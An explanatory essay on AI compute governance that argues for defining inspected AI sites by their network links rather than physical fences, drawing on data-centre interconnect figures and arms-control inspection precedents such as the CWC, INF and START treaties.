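# Network boundaries instead of physical fences as the perimeter of an AI site

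## Inspection perimeters and the links between AI data centres

Governments that agree to limit the training of AI models will want to inspect one another's data centres, and their agreement will have to define where an inspected site begins and ends. A company might train one model on 200,000 AI chips, split evenly between two campuses 1,000 kilometres apart and linked by leased fibre. An inspector at one campus could count the chips, read the power meters and check the locks, and everything the company showed her might be true, but she would see only half of the computation. The clearest sign of the other half would be the fibre leaving the building. If the agreement caps the computing used to train a single model, her total would be half the real figure.

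A perimeter defines what an inspector may examine, secure and monitor. The operator, which runs the chips and has to show compliance (the technical literature often calls it the "prover"), needs a perimeter to keep inspectors out of the rest of its business. The verifier, who checks compliance, needs one because she can vouch only for what lies inside it. The obvious perimeter is a fence with a gate. The alternative is a network boundary, which consists of the points where data links enter or leave a set of AI chips. The verifier watches the traffic at those points.

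The argument for a network boundary has four premises: a training run spread over several sites must exchange data, the exchange must cross links between the sites, the inspector knows all the links, and she can tell the exchange apart from the traffic that the agreement permits. If all four hold, two campuses can't secretly work as one, however they are fenced. If any fails, a company with a fibre route between the campuses may be able to combine them undetected. Judging the argument requires knowing how AI data centres move data and why they move so much.

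### From the chip to the wide-area link

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google designs its own, which it calls TPUs. A server typically holds eight GPUs, and a rack holds several servers. Chips that sit close together exchange data fastest. In Microsoft's Fairwater data centres, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, a rack holds up to 72 GPUs, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) puts the bandwidth between them at 1.8 terabytes. That presumably means per second, and since engineers otherwise quote data rates in bits, eight to the byte, it comes to 14.4 terabits per second. Between racks the rate drops to 800 gigabits per second, roughly an order of magnitude less. (A terabit is a thousand gigabits and a petabit is a thousand terabits. From here on, rates are in bits per second and bytes measure only amounts of data.)

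Switches join the racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one job as though they were one machine. Microsoft describes a building with hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single flat network. The building has two storeys because stacking the racks shortens the cables between them. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a network that links 134,000 TPUs and can carry up to 47 petabits per second between two equal halves of the network.

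A wide-area link is any data connection that leaves a building or campus, whether by fibre, radio or satellite. Operators use fibre to join clusters.

An optical fibre carries no data until it has transmission equipment at both ends, so a lease for the fibre alone doesn't show its capacity. Dark fibre is fibre leased without that equipment, and the tenant decides how much data it carries. Lit capacity is the rate that the installed equipment can carry, which may be far below what the glass allows and far above the rate in use. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) shows how much capacity depends on the equipment. Meta uses simple optics over distances up to about 10 kilometres. Over longer distances, it sends 64 signals of 800 gigabits per second each down one pair of fibres, for a total of 51.2 terabits per second, and so needs one sixty-fourth as many fibres for the same traffic.

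The equipment has also shrunk. Meta used to light its long-distance fibre with separate boxes that drew up to 2 kilowatts for every 4.8 to 6.4 terabits per second. Now it uses plug-in modules in the router, which add 10 to 15 watts each. An inspector can't determine the lit capacity by counting fibre strands, and a count of the modules is only valid until someone adds more. Long routes leave a larger physical footprint because beyond about 150 kilometres the signal needs amplifier sites along the way, which Meta expects to be big.

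### Training traffic and user traffic

Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south" traffic. It includes users' questions and the answers to them, diagnostics, and administrator logins. Traffic between machines inside the data centre is called "east-west" traffic.

Far less data moves north-south than inside the fabric. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya (2026) estimates north-south traffic for a standard block of 256 GPUs that answers users. Based on throughput figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the block would produce about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Each token takes roughly 250 bytes to send, including packaging, so the block would send 0.77 gigabits per second. For 200,000 GPUs the total is about 600 gigabits per second, which a single 800-gigabit port could carry. This is a theoretical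 estimate for text on one generation of chips, and video would presumably need far more. But even if real traffic were 100 times higher, an allowance nacicankaya makes when costing the monitoring equipment, it would be 60 terabits per second. The 47 petabits per second inside Google's fabric is nearly 800 times that, with fewer chips.

Training fills those internal networks with traffic. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, and computes a gradient. The gradient contains one number for each parameter, which shows how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The computer then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process.

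One set of chips would take far too long over this, so operators use data parallelism, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe as training several copies of the model concurrently. Each copy works through its own share of the data, and then all the copies have to come back into agreement. In the standard version, $N$ copies begin step $t$ with the same weights $w_t$, copy $i$ computes a gradient $g_i$ from its own examples, and every copy then applies the same update:

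$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. No copy can form that average until the contributions of all the others have reached it. And the contributions are large, since a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per entry, one gradient is 2 terabytes.

This happens at every step, thousands upon thousands of times, and a delay anywhere holds up everyone. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, makes the point in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*: if any part of the process is slow, the rest of the GPUs sit idle until it finishes. (Low-communication training methods relax this. The copies work alone for many steps and then exchange their accumulated weight updates.)

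Answering users, which engineers call inference, differs from training because the weights no longer change. An operator can install the same finished model at ten sites, and each can answer questions without data from the others. A single copy of a large model may occupy many chips that constantly exchange data; DeepSeek spreads the answer-writing stage over 18 servers. But that traffic stays within the copy, and an operator has good reason to keep each copy in one building. Apart from traffic with users and administrators, such a site needs outside data only when the operator updates the model's weights. Much of the appeal of a network boundary is that limiting heavy traffic between sites could stop a conventional joint training run while leaving the service to users largely unaffected.

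The terms "north-south" and "east-west" are less useful for the two-campus company. Gradients sent from one campus to the other are north-south traffic for each building but internal traffic for the training job. Companies also wire these connections differently. According to Siman-Tov and Singh, Google's training across sites runs on its north-south network, which also connects the chips to storage. Meta instead extends its east-west network outwards. An agreement that exempted "east-west traffic" from monitoring would therefore exempt different traffic at different companies, so it would be better to name the physical links.

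### How operators join their sites

The hypothetical two-campus company resembles a real case. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Atlanta site to its Wisconsin site, and that the two would work together on training. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Light takes at least 5 or 6 milliseconds to travel that distance through glass in each direction, and adding more fibre does not reduce the delay. Microsoft's Alistair Speirs nevertheless describes the arrangement as "a network of sites supporting that one job", and Microsoft says OpenAI is among the network's users.

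Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the connections, some of it new and some acquired years ago and repurposed, although Microsoft describes all of it as new in a companion post. The industry usually counts each strand separately. If Microsoft did so here, the total would be enough for only about 170 strands between Wisconsin and Atlanta, and not all of it runs on that route. Microsoft does not state the data rate between the two sites or which models, if any, it has trained across them.

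Meta publishes more numbers, for shorter distances. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a layer of switches that joins the networks of separate buildings and regions into one cluster. The layer carries 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. At 51.2 terabits per second for each pair of fibres, that would take about 310 to 940 pairs. Even so, the cluster networks below can typically send this layer about 4.5 times as much data as it can accept, so a job that spans buildings has to send less data between them than within them. Meta doesn't give the distances, but it says in an account of its backbone that it looked for expansion sites as close as possible to existing ones, because delay hurts performance, and that its first links needed no amplifiers on the way, which puts them under 150 kilometres. The connection between one such pair of sites already has twice the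 capacity of the global backbone that Meta had spent ten years building.

In New Albany, Ohio, Meta has joined its own buildings, leased space, cloud capacity and large tents (each with 19,008 GPUs and 34 megawatts) into a single training machine, according to @Scale's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026). The fibre runs in trenches up to 20 feet deep under almost every road in the local business park, with more than 200,000 fibres on each path. It totals 2.1 million kilometres, over ten times Microsoft's national figure, within a radius that @Scale gives as 5 kilometres in one place and 10 in another. A fence around the whole machine would also enclose public roads and other companies' building sites.

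Google Cloud says that it has the capability to connect more than one million TPUs across several sites into one training cluster. Siman-Tov and Singh explain that linking sites is useful because training now demands more power and space than a single data centre has. Neither source gives the distances between sites. The evidence about OpenAI's own training is second-hand. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5, and add that the distances are not public.

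Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, often at a launch, and saying that a product can connect data centres doesn't show that anyone has recently used it to train a frontier model. The trenches are stronger evidence, because companies wouldn't dig under a business park just for publicity.

### Whether one site will be enough

Some people who work on verification expect the problem to fade. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, a working draft from mid-2026, proposes a monitoring scheme for rival states. In the comments, a reader asks whether the scheme would have to forbid training across data centres. A reply, evidently from the draft's author, calls this a tricky case because the bandwidth is extreme and the links are hard to secure. But it says this isn't an immediate dealbreaker, since the size of the coming megaclusters "will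 probably eliminate the need for inter-datacenter pretraining". (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text.) If an operator insisted on it anyway, the verifier could treat each cluster as a separate unit and check randomly chosen fibres with network taps, which copy the traffic on a link.

Single sites are growing, but so are training runs. Meta's Prometheus is to reach 1 gigawatt, and its Hyperion campus in Louisiana is to pass 2 gigawatts by 2030. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training run will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A 5-gigawatt run would need two and a half times the power of a 2-gigawatt campus, though Hyperion could end up well above 2 gigawatts, and the training projections could easily be off by a factor of two.

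Operators usually spread computing across several sites because of limits on electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI looked for spare capacity at existing American gas plants, and the best single location it found, in Maryland, had about 800 megawatts. Its hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster needed 23 plants between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia. Epoch AI didn't count plants that an operator might build for itself, so the study doesn't prove that a 10-gigawatt campus is impossible. But Microsoft says that the availability of land and power has made it necessary to spread the work over different places, and Meta says that its needs outgrew its existing campuses, even counting the undeveloped land next to them. Fairwater is the kind of megacluster that the forecast describes, and Microsoft has connected it to another.

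Part of the disagreement may be over the definition of "site". New Albany can be counted as many data centres or as one site. If a site can include everything within 10 kilometres, Meta's practice fits the forecast quite well, and the fibre under the roads counts as internal wiring. Wisconsin and Atlanta are too far apart to count as one site under any such definition. On present evidence, it is safer to assume that at least some operators will keep training across long distances.

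The forecast concerns what operators will need, but a verifier also has to consider what they could do. A company may want to split a run to stay under a cap on computing, even if one site has enough electricity for it. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run into smaller workloads at different providers so that none of them reaches the threshold for oversight. Bigger campuses don't remove that motive, and splitting a run may not require large amounts of fibre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model of 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

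## Defining an AI site by a fence or by its network links

Arms-control treaties have set perimeters around suspect sites for decades, and they specify in detail where a perimeter may run and what inspectors may do there. This physical perimeter marks where the site is, limits inspectors' access, closes the exits, and preserves what is inside until inspectors have seen it. A network boundary can serve only some of these purposes.

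### What a fence does for an inspector

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member state that suspects another of a breach to demand an inspection of a site there. The rules for these "challenge inspections" are in Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The accusing state marks a requested perimeter on a diagram, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second, which is about 30 metres on the ground. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security enclosure. Because the host country transports the inspectors, they may use positioning equipment to check that they have arrived at the right site.

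If the host objects to the requested perimeter, it has 24 hours from the team's arrival in the country to propose an alternative. The alternative must contain the entire requested perimeter and should normally stay close to it. The two sides then negotiate, and if they haven't agreed within 72 hours of the team reaching the site, the host's alternative becomes the final perimeter. The host can therefore enlarge the perimeter, but it can't exclude a building that was inside the requested one.

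Inside the perimeter, the host still controls much of what the inspectors see. It must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but the two sides negotiate how far the access goes, an arrangement called managed access. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings, which the inspectors choose. Logging off computers at a data centre could hide the activity that the inspectors came to check, whereas at a chemical plant it protects secrets that may have little to do with the inspection.

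Monitoring of the exits begins before the final perimeter is agreed. Within 12 hours of the inspection team's arrival in the country, the host has to start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. Once on site, the inspectors keep their own logs, photographs and videos, working from a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may go to any other part of the perimeter to look for further exits, and they may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. They may not search people, departing private cars, or anything entering the site. These limits matter little when the evidence is a tank or a reactor vessel, but an employee could carry a copy of a model out of a data centre in a coat pocket.

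The timetable also suits evidence that lasts for days. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and may wait another 12 hours before it starts recording traffic out of the site, so the exits may go unmonitored for a day or longer. Inspectors may get access five days after the notice. Chemicals leave residues, and inspectors at the perimeter may take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent. An AI operator, by contrast, could stop a training run within minutes and delete most of its records the same day.

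A challenge inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, which is too short to cover a process that can run for months. A better model is the continuous monitoring of factory gates under the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each gained the right to monitor the gates of one factory on the other's territory for 13 years. The American factory, at Magna in Utah, had made the banned Pershing II. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one, so American inspectors had to tell the two apart at the gate.

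The rules required the host to maintain an agreed perimeter and to send every vehicle that could hold a banned missile through a single designated portal. The portal could have at most one road and one rail line, no more than 50 metres apart. The site could have at most two other exits, both fitted with sensors, and aircraft could land inside only in an emergency. Inspectors could also patrol the perimeter. Lifflander (2012) recounts in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 and checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. Thirty was the most that the inspection protocol allowed, according to the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

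Inspectors at the portal let a vehicle through without further inspection if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. The host had to declare larger shipments in advance. If it declared that a large vehicle held no such missile, inspectors could look inside, and the host had to prove that any large container in the vehicle did not hold one. If it declared a permitted missile, inspectors could measure and image the canister, and eight times a year they could open one and measure the stages.

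Even this size test required negotiation. In May 1988 the Soviet side promised that nothing smaller than an SS-20's launch canister but as large as the missile without its front section (14 metres long) would leave the plant. In return, the Americans agreed not to inspect anything smaller than the canister. The treaty also counted a missile's longest stage as a complete missile, in case someone moved one in pieces. These rules work because a missile is useless below a certain size. Data has no such minimum size, and an operator can cut a gradient into packets of any size and send them over any number of links.

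The START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, had the clearest rule for freezing a site. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, the host had to stop removing missiles, launchers, and any container or covered object large enough to hold one within an hour after the inspecting side named the site. The freeze lasted until the inspectors finished their preliminary procedures. START also had permanent monitoring, and the equipment list in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* begins with television cameras at the portal.

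The START protocol also covers sites made up of separate parts connected by roads, which makes it the nearest precedent for two linked campuses. The roads are marked on the site diagram. If a missile is on one of them when inspectors arrive, the host must tell the inspectors its type, approximate location and arrival time, and must have it back on site within 18 hours of the start of the inspection. A container on the road between the parts is exempt from the freeze until it enters one of them. The negotiators evidently accepted that a site could have gaps, provided that both sides knew which roads crossed them.

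### A boundary made of links

A network boundary starts from a set of AI chips instead of a piece of land. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend the same starting point for locating a country's AI computing. They would track chips rather than rely on spotting secret data centres, partly because distributed training will allow many data centres to act as one and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow.

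Let $S$ be a set of chips together with the switches and storage that serve them. The network boundary of $S$ consists of the data links that have one end inside $S$ and the other end outside it:

$$\partial S = \{(u,v) : u \in S,\; v \notin S\}$$

The verifier puts her equipment at the points where these links meet the set, usually ports on its outermost switches or routers. If link $e$ can carry $c_e$ bits per second, the whole boundary can carry

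$$C(S) = \sum_{e \in \partial S} c_e$$

A link of any length is part of the boundary if it connects chips in $S$ to chips outside it. This can include a cable across an aisle, whereas a 1,000-kilometre fibre is internal wiring if both ends are in $S$.

Every set of chips has a network boundary, from a single server to all the data centres in a country, so an agreement has to specify which sets count as sites. One possible rule would count two groups of chips as one site if the links between them could carry data at a combined rate of $T$ or more over all routes. The rule has to add up the routes because an operator could otherwise evade it by replacing one fast link with a hundred slow ones, or by sending the data through a third data centre. Meta's paired regions would be one site under almost any threshold.

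A threshold is harder to choose for smaller links. Two sites that each send their users 600 gigabits per second of text, nacicankaya's estimate for 200,000 GPUs, could in principle exchange data at that rate over the public internet. Any threshold below that rate would count them as one site even if they were unrelated. But the low-communication run that Douillard describes needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, though for a small model. Capacity alone can't distinguish two unrelated sites from two that train together slowly, so the verifier also has to look at the traffic on links in this range.

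Other proposals also limit networking. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts a data centre as unauthorised if it exceeds an agreement's limit on computing capacity or networking. That approach takes the data centre as the unit and measures its networking, whereas a network boundary uses the links to determine what the unit is.

Of the fence's functions, closing the exits transfers best to a network boundary. The verifier can copy the traffic at the ports with network taps or slow it with a bandwidth cap, much as the INF inspectors used one portal and a set of scales. Hardware can still leave through the door, so a network boundary also depends on physical exit monitoring. If the operator wheels a rack out of the building, the set $S$ that the verifier is guarding no longer matches the chips that she counted. In Scher and Thiergart's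 low-tech option for establishing where chips are, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, and install security cameras to make sure that the declared chips stay there.

With a network boundary, the verifier usually needs access only to the room where the fibres come in, which suits an operator who wants to keep her away from everything else. She still has to enter the halls now and then to check for other links. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that an inspector using only her senses would notice little in a data centre beyond what she came to examine, such as the building's layout, the hardware and its connections. It treats scale as the bigger problem, because the world already has millions of AI chips and nobody could keep re-inspecting them all. It proposes that inspectors check all of a data centre's hardware once and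 then return to check small portions or random samples.

Freezing a site's contents is the function of a fence that a network boundary replaces worst. A record of the traffic shows what crossed the boundary, and a hash commitment can stop the operator from later substituting other data for what it sent. But the operator could still wipe the machines inside, even if the links were cut, and cutting them would interrupt the service to users. Something like START's one-hour rule would have to apply to the stored records and the chips themselves.

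### Enclosures, fixed sets and firewalls

Several other ideas in the verification literature and in ordinary computer security sound like a network boundary. Harack and colleagues discuss digital perimeters and hardware enclosures of different sizes as security boundaries for AI hardware, along with ways for both sides to verify the hardware and code and to run confidential computations. An enclosure is meant to let both sides trust the machines inside it. It can be as small as one chip or as large as a whole data centre that both sides have verified. For the single-chip case, Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal in which a secure processor supervises an AI chip, for instance inside a casing that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A network boundary requires much less. The machines inside can run any code, and the verifier learns about them only what she can infer from their traffic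 and from her visits.

The "fixed set" comes from work by Kulp and colleagues (2024), whom Scher and Thiergart also credit with an earlier discussion of limits on the bandwidth between chips. A fixed set is a group of chips with fast connections to each other and only slow ones to anything else. Scher and Thiergart's example is 128 chips whose external bandwidth is enough for sending text to users but too low for training gradients. nacicankaya estimates that 128 GPUs would need about 0.4 gigabits per second to answer users. A conventional training run sends a gradient at every step, and a single gradient of a trillion-parameter model would take more than 11 hours to send through a connection of that size.

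A fixed set of chips has a network boundary with very little capacity. It is stricter than a network boundary alone, because it prescribes the size of the group and keeps the chips from ever joining a larger one. Scher and Thiergart think limits of this kind would need physical access, but only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. However, these limits would also break up a cluster that an agreement allowed to train. A campus of 200,000 chips would become more than 1,500 separate groups, none of which could take part efficiently in a large run. That may be acceptable for a site that is only supposed to answer users. A network boundary can surround the whole campus without restricting the training inside it.

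Most engineers probably think first of an ordinary company's network perimeter, which is made of firewalls and login systems. It protects the company from outsiders, and the company's own staff configure it. In verification, the operator is the party under suspicion, so a device that the operator controls proves very little. Companies also normally treat a private fibre between two of their campuses as part of the internal network, behind the firewall, although it is the link that a verifier most needs to watch.

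### The argument and what would refute it

The list below pairs each of the four premises behind the network boundary with the kind of evidence that would falsify it.

1. A distributed run must exchange data between its sites. A training method whose sites never communicate, and which still produces what a joint run would have produced, would falsify this.
2. The exchange crosses data links. An operator who moves the data some other way, for example by sending drives in a van, would falsify it.
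3. The verifier knows all the links. A single undeclared fibre, radio or satellite connection that is fast enough for the run would falsify it.
4. The verifier can tell the exchange apart from permitted traffic. A run whose traffic has the same volume, timing and appearance as the traffic that the site is allowed to send would falsify it.

The claim that a run must exchange data is nearly true by definition. If two campuses never send each other anything, most people would say they have carried out two runs. A less clear case is an operator that trains several specialised models in isolation and combines them once, at the end. This still takes one transfer, so the claim holds, but the verifier has only one chance to notice the transfer. Watching the traffic can't settle whether a cap on computing should treat the combined model as one run, because that depends on what the cap is for.

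Defining a site by its network links assumes that the data exchanged during training crosses those links. Links are convenient but not physically necessary, since the data could be carried on a drive in a van. This would be impractically slow for conventional training, which exchanges data at every step, but the assumption gets weaker as exchanges become rarer. The chemical weapons rules exempt people and private cars from searches, so an AI agreement that copied them would leave this route open.

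Knowing all the links is hard because it requires knowing that there are no others. Harack and colleagues point to the same difficulty with personnel, because an operator can show who its staff are but struggles to show that nobody else is working there. The INF negotiators had an easier problem, since a missile leaves by road or rail, patrols can see a road, and the treaty allowed at most three exits. An optical fibre, by contrast, is about as thick as a hair and can share a duct with a power cable. With the equipment that Meta uses, a single pair of fibres could carry some 85 times the estimated user traffic of a site with 200,000 GPUs, so the verifier needs an exact count of the links.

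The analogy with missiles helps least with recognising what crosses the boundary. The inspectors at Votkinsk could distinguish a permitted missile from a banned one by the length and diameter of its stages, which nobody could change to get a missile through the gate. The operator of an AI site can change almost everything about its traffic by encrypting, compressing, delaying or splitting the data, or by padding it to look like something else. The exchanges in Douillard's run would add less than 1 per cent to the traffic that a large site might send to its users. A bandwidth cap would ease the problem because it relies on a weaker assumption than recognition does, that permitted traffic needs less bandwidth than a useful exchange. Scher and Thiergart rely on this assumption for their 128 chips. It is much more plausible for text from a small group of chips than for a large campus that also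 has to send video, backups and finished models.

An operator who wants to cheat picks the route that looks weakest to it. The verifier's chance of catching a distributed run is therefore closer to her chance on that route than to the product of the premises' probabilities, which would be about 66 per cent if each were 90 per cent. A very good tap on the declared links adds little if an undeclared fibre is easy to hide.

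### Four kinds of site

A single campus with several buildings is the easiest case. If the operator owns the land, one fence can enclose everything, the network boundary consists of the fibres that leave the campus, and both definitions cover the same chips. The definitions differ in a place like New Albany, where Meta's buildings stand among other companies' premises. Inspectors at a perimeter drawn under the chemical weapons annex would spend much of their time there logging other companies' vehicles. A network boundary around Meta's chips alone excludes the neighbours. It must enclose all of Meta's buildings together, because separate boundaries would require the verifier to monitor all the fibres between them.

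Defining a site by its network links leaves much of the internal wiring under streets that no inspector guards, where someone could splice in an extra connection. As a partial remedy, the operator could mark every duct on a site diagram, as START's diagrams marked the roads between the parts of a missile base, and the verifier could check the ducts against it.

A fence is harder to apply to a hall that several companies share. Data-centre landlords often rent out caged areas in one large room. Under the annex, a perimeter has to stay 10 metres outside any building, so it can't enclose one tenant's cage without enclosing every other tenant's. Managed access would let the other tenants cover their equipment, but they might well object to having inspectors there at all. Harack and colleagues advise states not to keep military hardware and other sensitive assets in the same place as AI infrastructure,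 and a shared hall makes that more likely to happen.

A network boundary can follow the tenant's own racks if it includes every link that leaves them. An agreement that monitored only wide-area links would miss a cable between two cages in the same building. Two companies, each below a cap on computing, could join their chips with a few such cables in an afternoon. An inspector on foot has an advantage here because she can see a cable across an aisle. If the landlord owns the chips and rents them out by the hour as a cloud service, each customer's set of chips keeps changing, so it makes more sense to draw the boundary around the landlord's hardware and ask the landlord who used it.

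The proposal best fits two distant campuses connected by a leased wavelength, which is one colour of light on a fibre that a telecoms company owns and equips. The customer leases a fixed data rate, such as 800 gigabits per second, and, unlike a tenant of dark fibre, can't raise it by installing better equipment. If fences define the perimeter, the verifier sees two sites with no visible connection. The chemical weapons rules offer no way to treat them as one site, because an alternative perimeter has to stay close to the requested one. START is a closer precedent because it covered sites whose separate parts were joined by roads, but the concern there was vehicles on the roads, while data travels between these campuses as light.

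An agreement that uses a network boundary can treat the two campuses as one site or two. If they are one site, the leased wavelength is internal wiring and the cap applies to their total computing. If they are two, the wavelength crosses both boundaries, and the verifier can monitor it at either end, or at both ends and compare the records. At 800 gigabits per second, sending a 2-terabyte gradient takes 20 seconds. That delay would greatly slow a run that exchanges gradients at every step but barely affect one that exchanges them rarely, so the link's modest speed doesn't by itself show whether the campuses are training together.

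Fences work poorly as a perimeter if the operator hides its chips in dozens of small rooms, each with an ordinary broadband line. The INF treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, so inspecting 60 rooms once each would use up all three years' allowance. Wasil and colleagues say that satellite images and other remote methods are weaker when computing is spread over smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that cheats on a ban on large training runs to do so covertly, perhaps with highly distributed training, and conclude that it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will work with minimal loss of efficiency.

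It is less clear how much damage such a scheme could do. Sixty rooms with 128 chips each would hold 7,680 chips, about 4 per cent of the two-campus company's total. Uploading one uncompressed gradient of a trillion-parameter model at 1 gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, so the rooms would have to exchange data rarely, compress it heavily or train a smaller model. Harack and colleagues also assume that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given number of chips can do. If they are right, 7,680 chips may eventually be enough to worry about.

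A network boundary around each room would consist of one slow line, which is easy to monitor if the verifier knows about the room. She doesn't need to know about all 60 rooms. If she monitors even one that takes part in the run, its exchanges with the others have to cross a boundary she watches. If she knows of none, she has no set $S$ to draw a boundary around and has to find the chips first.

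## What an operator would declare about its links

A verifier who needs to know every link will start with the operator's list. Outside records can help her check whether the list is complete, but only if each entry is specific enough to compare with them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that includes a list of this kind. The draft, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban large training runs. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its larger groups of AI chips, and would have to update it at least every 90 days after that. The register would give the chips' location, type and quantity, serial numbers where available, and "associated interconnects". The draft's definitions don't cover interconnects, and an engineer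 could fairly take the word to mean only the cabling inside a cluster, which would leave out the fibre to the next campus.

### An example entry

The two-campus company might declare one of its cables like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| End points | Panel 3, cable room, campus A; panel 1, cable room, campus B |
| Route | 1,150 km; map attached, with 12 amplifier sites and all splice points |
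| Owner and leaseholder | A telecoms company owns the cable; the operator has a 20-year right to use 24 pairs of fibres |
| Fibres | 24 pairs, of which 4 are lit |
| Lit capacity | 204.8 terabits per second in each direction |
| Purpose | Joint training; copying finished models |
| Dates of change | Fourth pair lit in March 2026; two more planned for January 2027 |

The end points have to be particular panels in particular rooms, because "campus A to campus B" could describe any number of cables. The verifier also needs to know the cable's route, since someone could open the cable along the way and connect a third site. The end points are little guide to it. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025) describes a trial in which the carrier Lumen and the equipment maker Ciena sent a signal 3,050 kilometres from Denver to Dallas, cities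 only a little over 1,000 kilometres apart in a straight line, though a test route may well be longer than one a customer would buy.

Different parties can own parts of a single cable. Meta owns one pair of fibres in Bifrost, a cable system that runs from Singapore to the US West Coast, according to RCR Wireless News' *Ciena and Meta claim record subsea transmission speed* (2026). To be complete, an entry for that link would have to name Meta, the owner of the cable system and anyone else who can get at the cable.

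A link's purpose is the easiest field to falsify, because a fibre that carries backups can also carry gradients. It is still worth declaring, because the verifier can compare it with the traffic and an agreement could treat a false answer as a breach in itself.

### Four measures of a link's size

The number of fibres changes only when the operator lays, buys or leases more, while lit capacity changes with the equipment at the ends. The contracted rate is what a customer has bought from a carrier, and it can be far below the lit capacity. In the Denver trial, a single channel of 1.2 terabits per second supported several kinds of service, which a carrier could sell to different customers. A company that lights its own fibre has no contracted rate. Actual use is the amount of data crossing the link, which varies from second to second.

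Suppose the company leases a pair of dark fibres, one for each direction, between two buildings 100 kilometres apart. With a 400-gigabit module at each end, a 2-terabyte gradient takes 40 seconds to cross. Replacing them with 800-gigabit modules cuts that to 20 seconds. Network World's *The race to 1.6T* reports that an industry body has published a specification for 1.6 terabits per second on one wavelength over 80 to 120 kilometres, though products are only now reaching compatibility tests. Installing one such module at each end would give the link four times its original capacity.

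But one wavelength uses only a small part of what the fibre can carry. If the pair holds $n$ channels of $r$ bits per second each, its lit capacity is $C = n \times r$. According to slides that Ciena (2026) presented at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, operators today put 128 channels of 400 gigabits on a pair, or 64 of 800 gigabits as Meta does:

$$128 \times 400\ \text{Gbit/s} = 64 \times 800\ \text{Gbit/s} = 51.2\ \text{Tbit/s}$$

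This is 128 times the company's original rate, and sending the gradient now takes about a third of a second. The company needs up to 128 modules at each end, plus devices that combine and separate the colours of light, but the fibre in between needs no work. At the 10 to 15 watts per module that Meta reports for its own equipment, 128 modules would draw less than 2 kilowatts, too little to notice on the power meters of a large campus.

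The two products in the equation are equal, presumably because a faster signal takes up a wider band of light. Faster modules therefore don't automatically raise the fibre's total capacity. Ciena's *WaveLogic 6 Extreme* advertises up to 1.6 terabits per second per wavelength, and Ciena's *1.6 Tb/s is here* says this is double what an earlier generation carried, but both pages present the gain largely as a way to buy fewer modules. A count of wavelengths is a poor measure of capacity for the verifier, because ten wavelengths could carry 4 terabits per second or 16.

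The maximum data rate of a fibre pair falls with distance. In the Bifrost trial, Meta's pair carried 18 terabits per second over 16,608 kilometres, about a third of the figure in the example. GlobeNewswire's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km in single* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment that sent 100 terabits per second through one fibre, using 92 channels spread over a much wider range of wavelengths than commercial systems use. The company couldn't match that on a long route by changing only the equipment at the ends, because the amplifiers along the way would also have to handle the wider range.

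A declared "maximum capacity" would therefore be a guess about future equipment. It seems better for the operator to declare the fibres and the make and number of the modules, and for the verifier to calculate the capacity from them. There may soon be fewer modules to count, since Ciena's slides also propose a single device that lights an entire fibre at once.

The average actual use would mislead her more than any of these figures. If the company used the pair in the example at full speed for 1 per cent of the time, it could send a complete gradient every 31 seconds, but the monthly report would show the link as 99 per cent idle.

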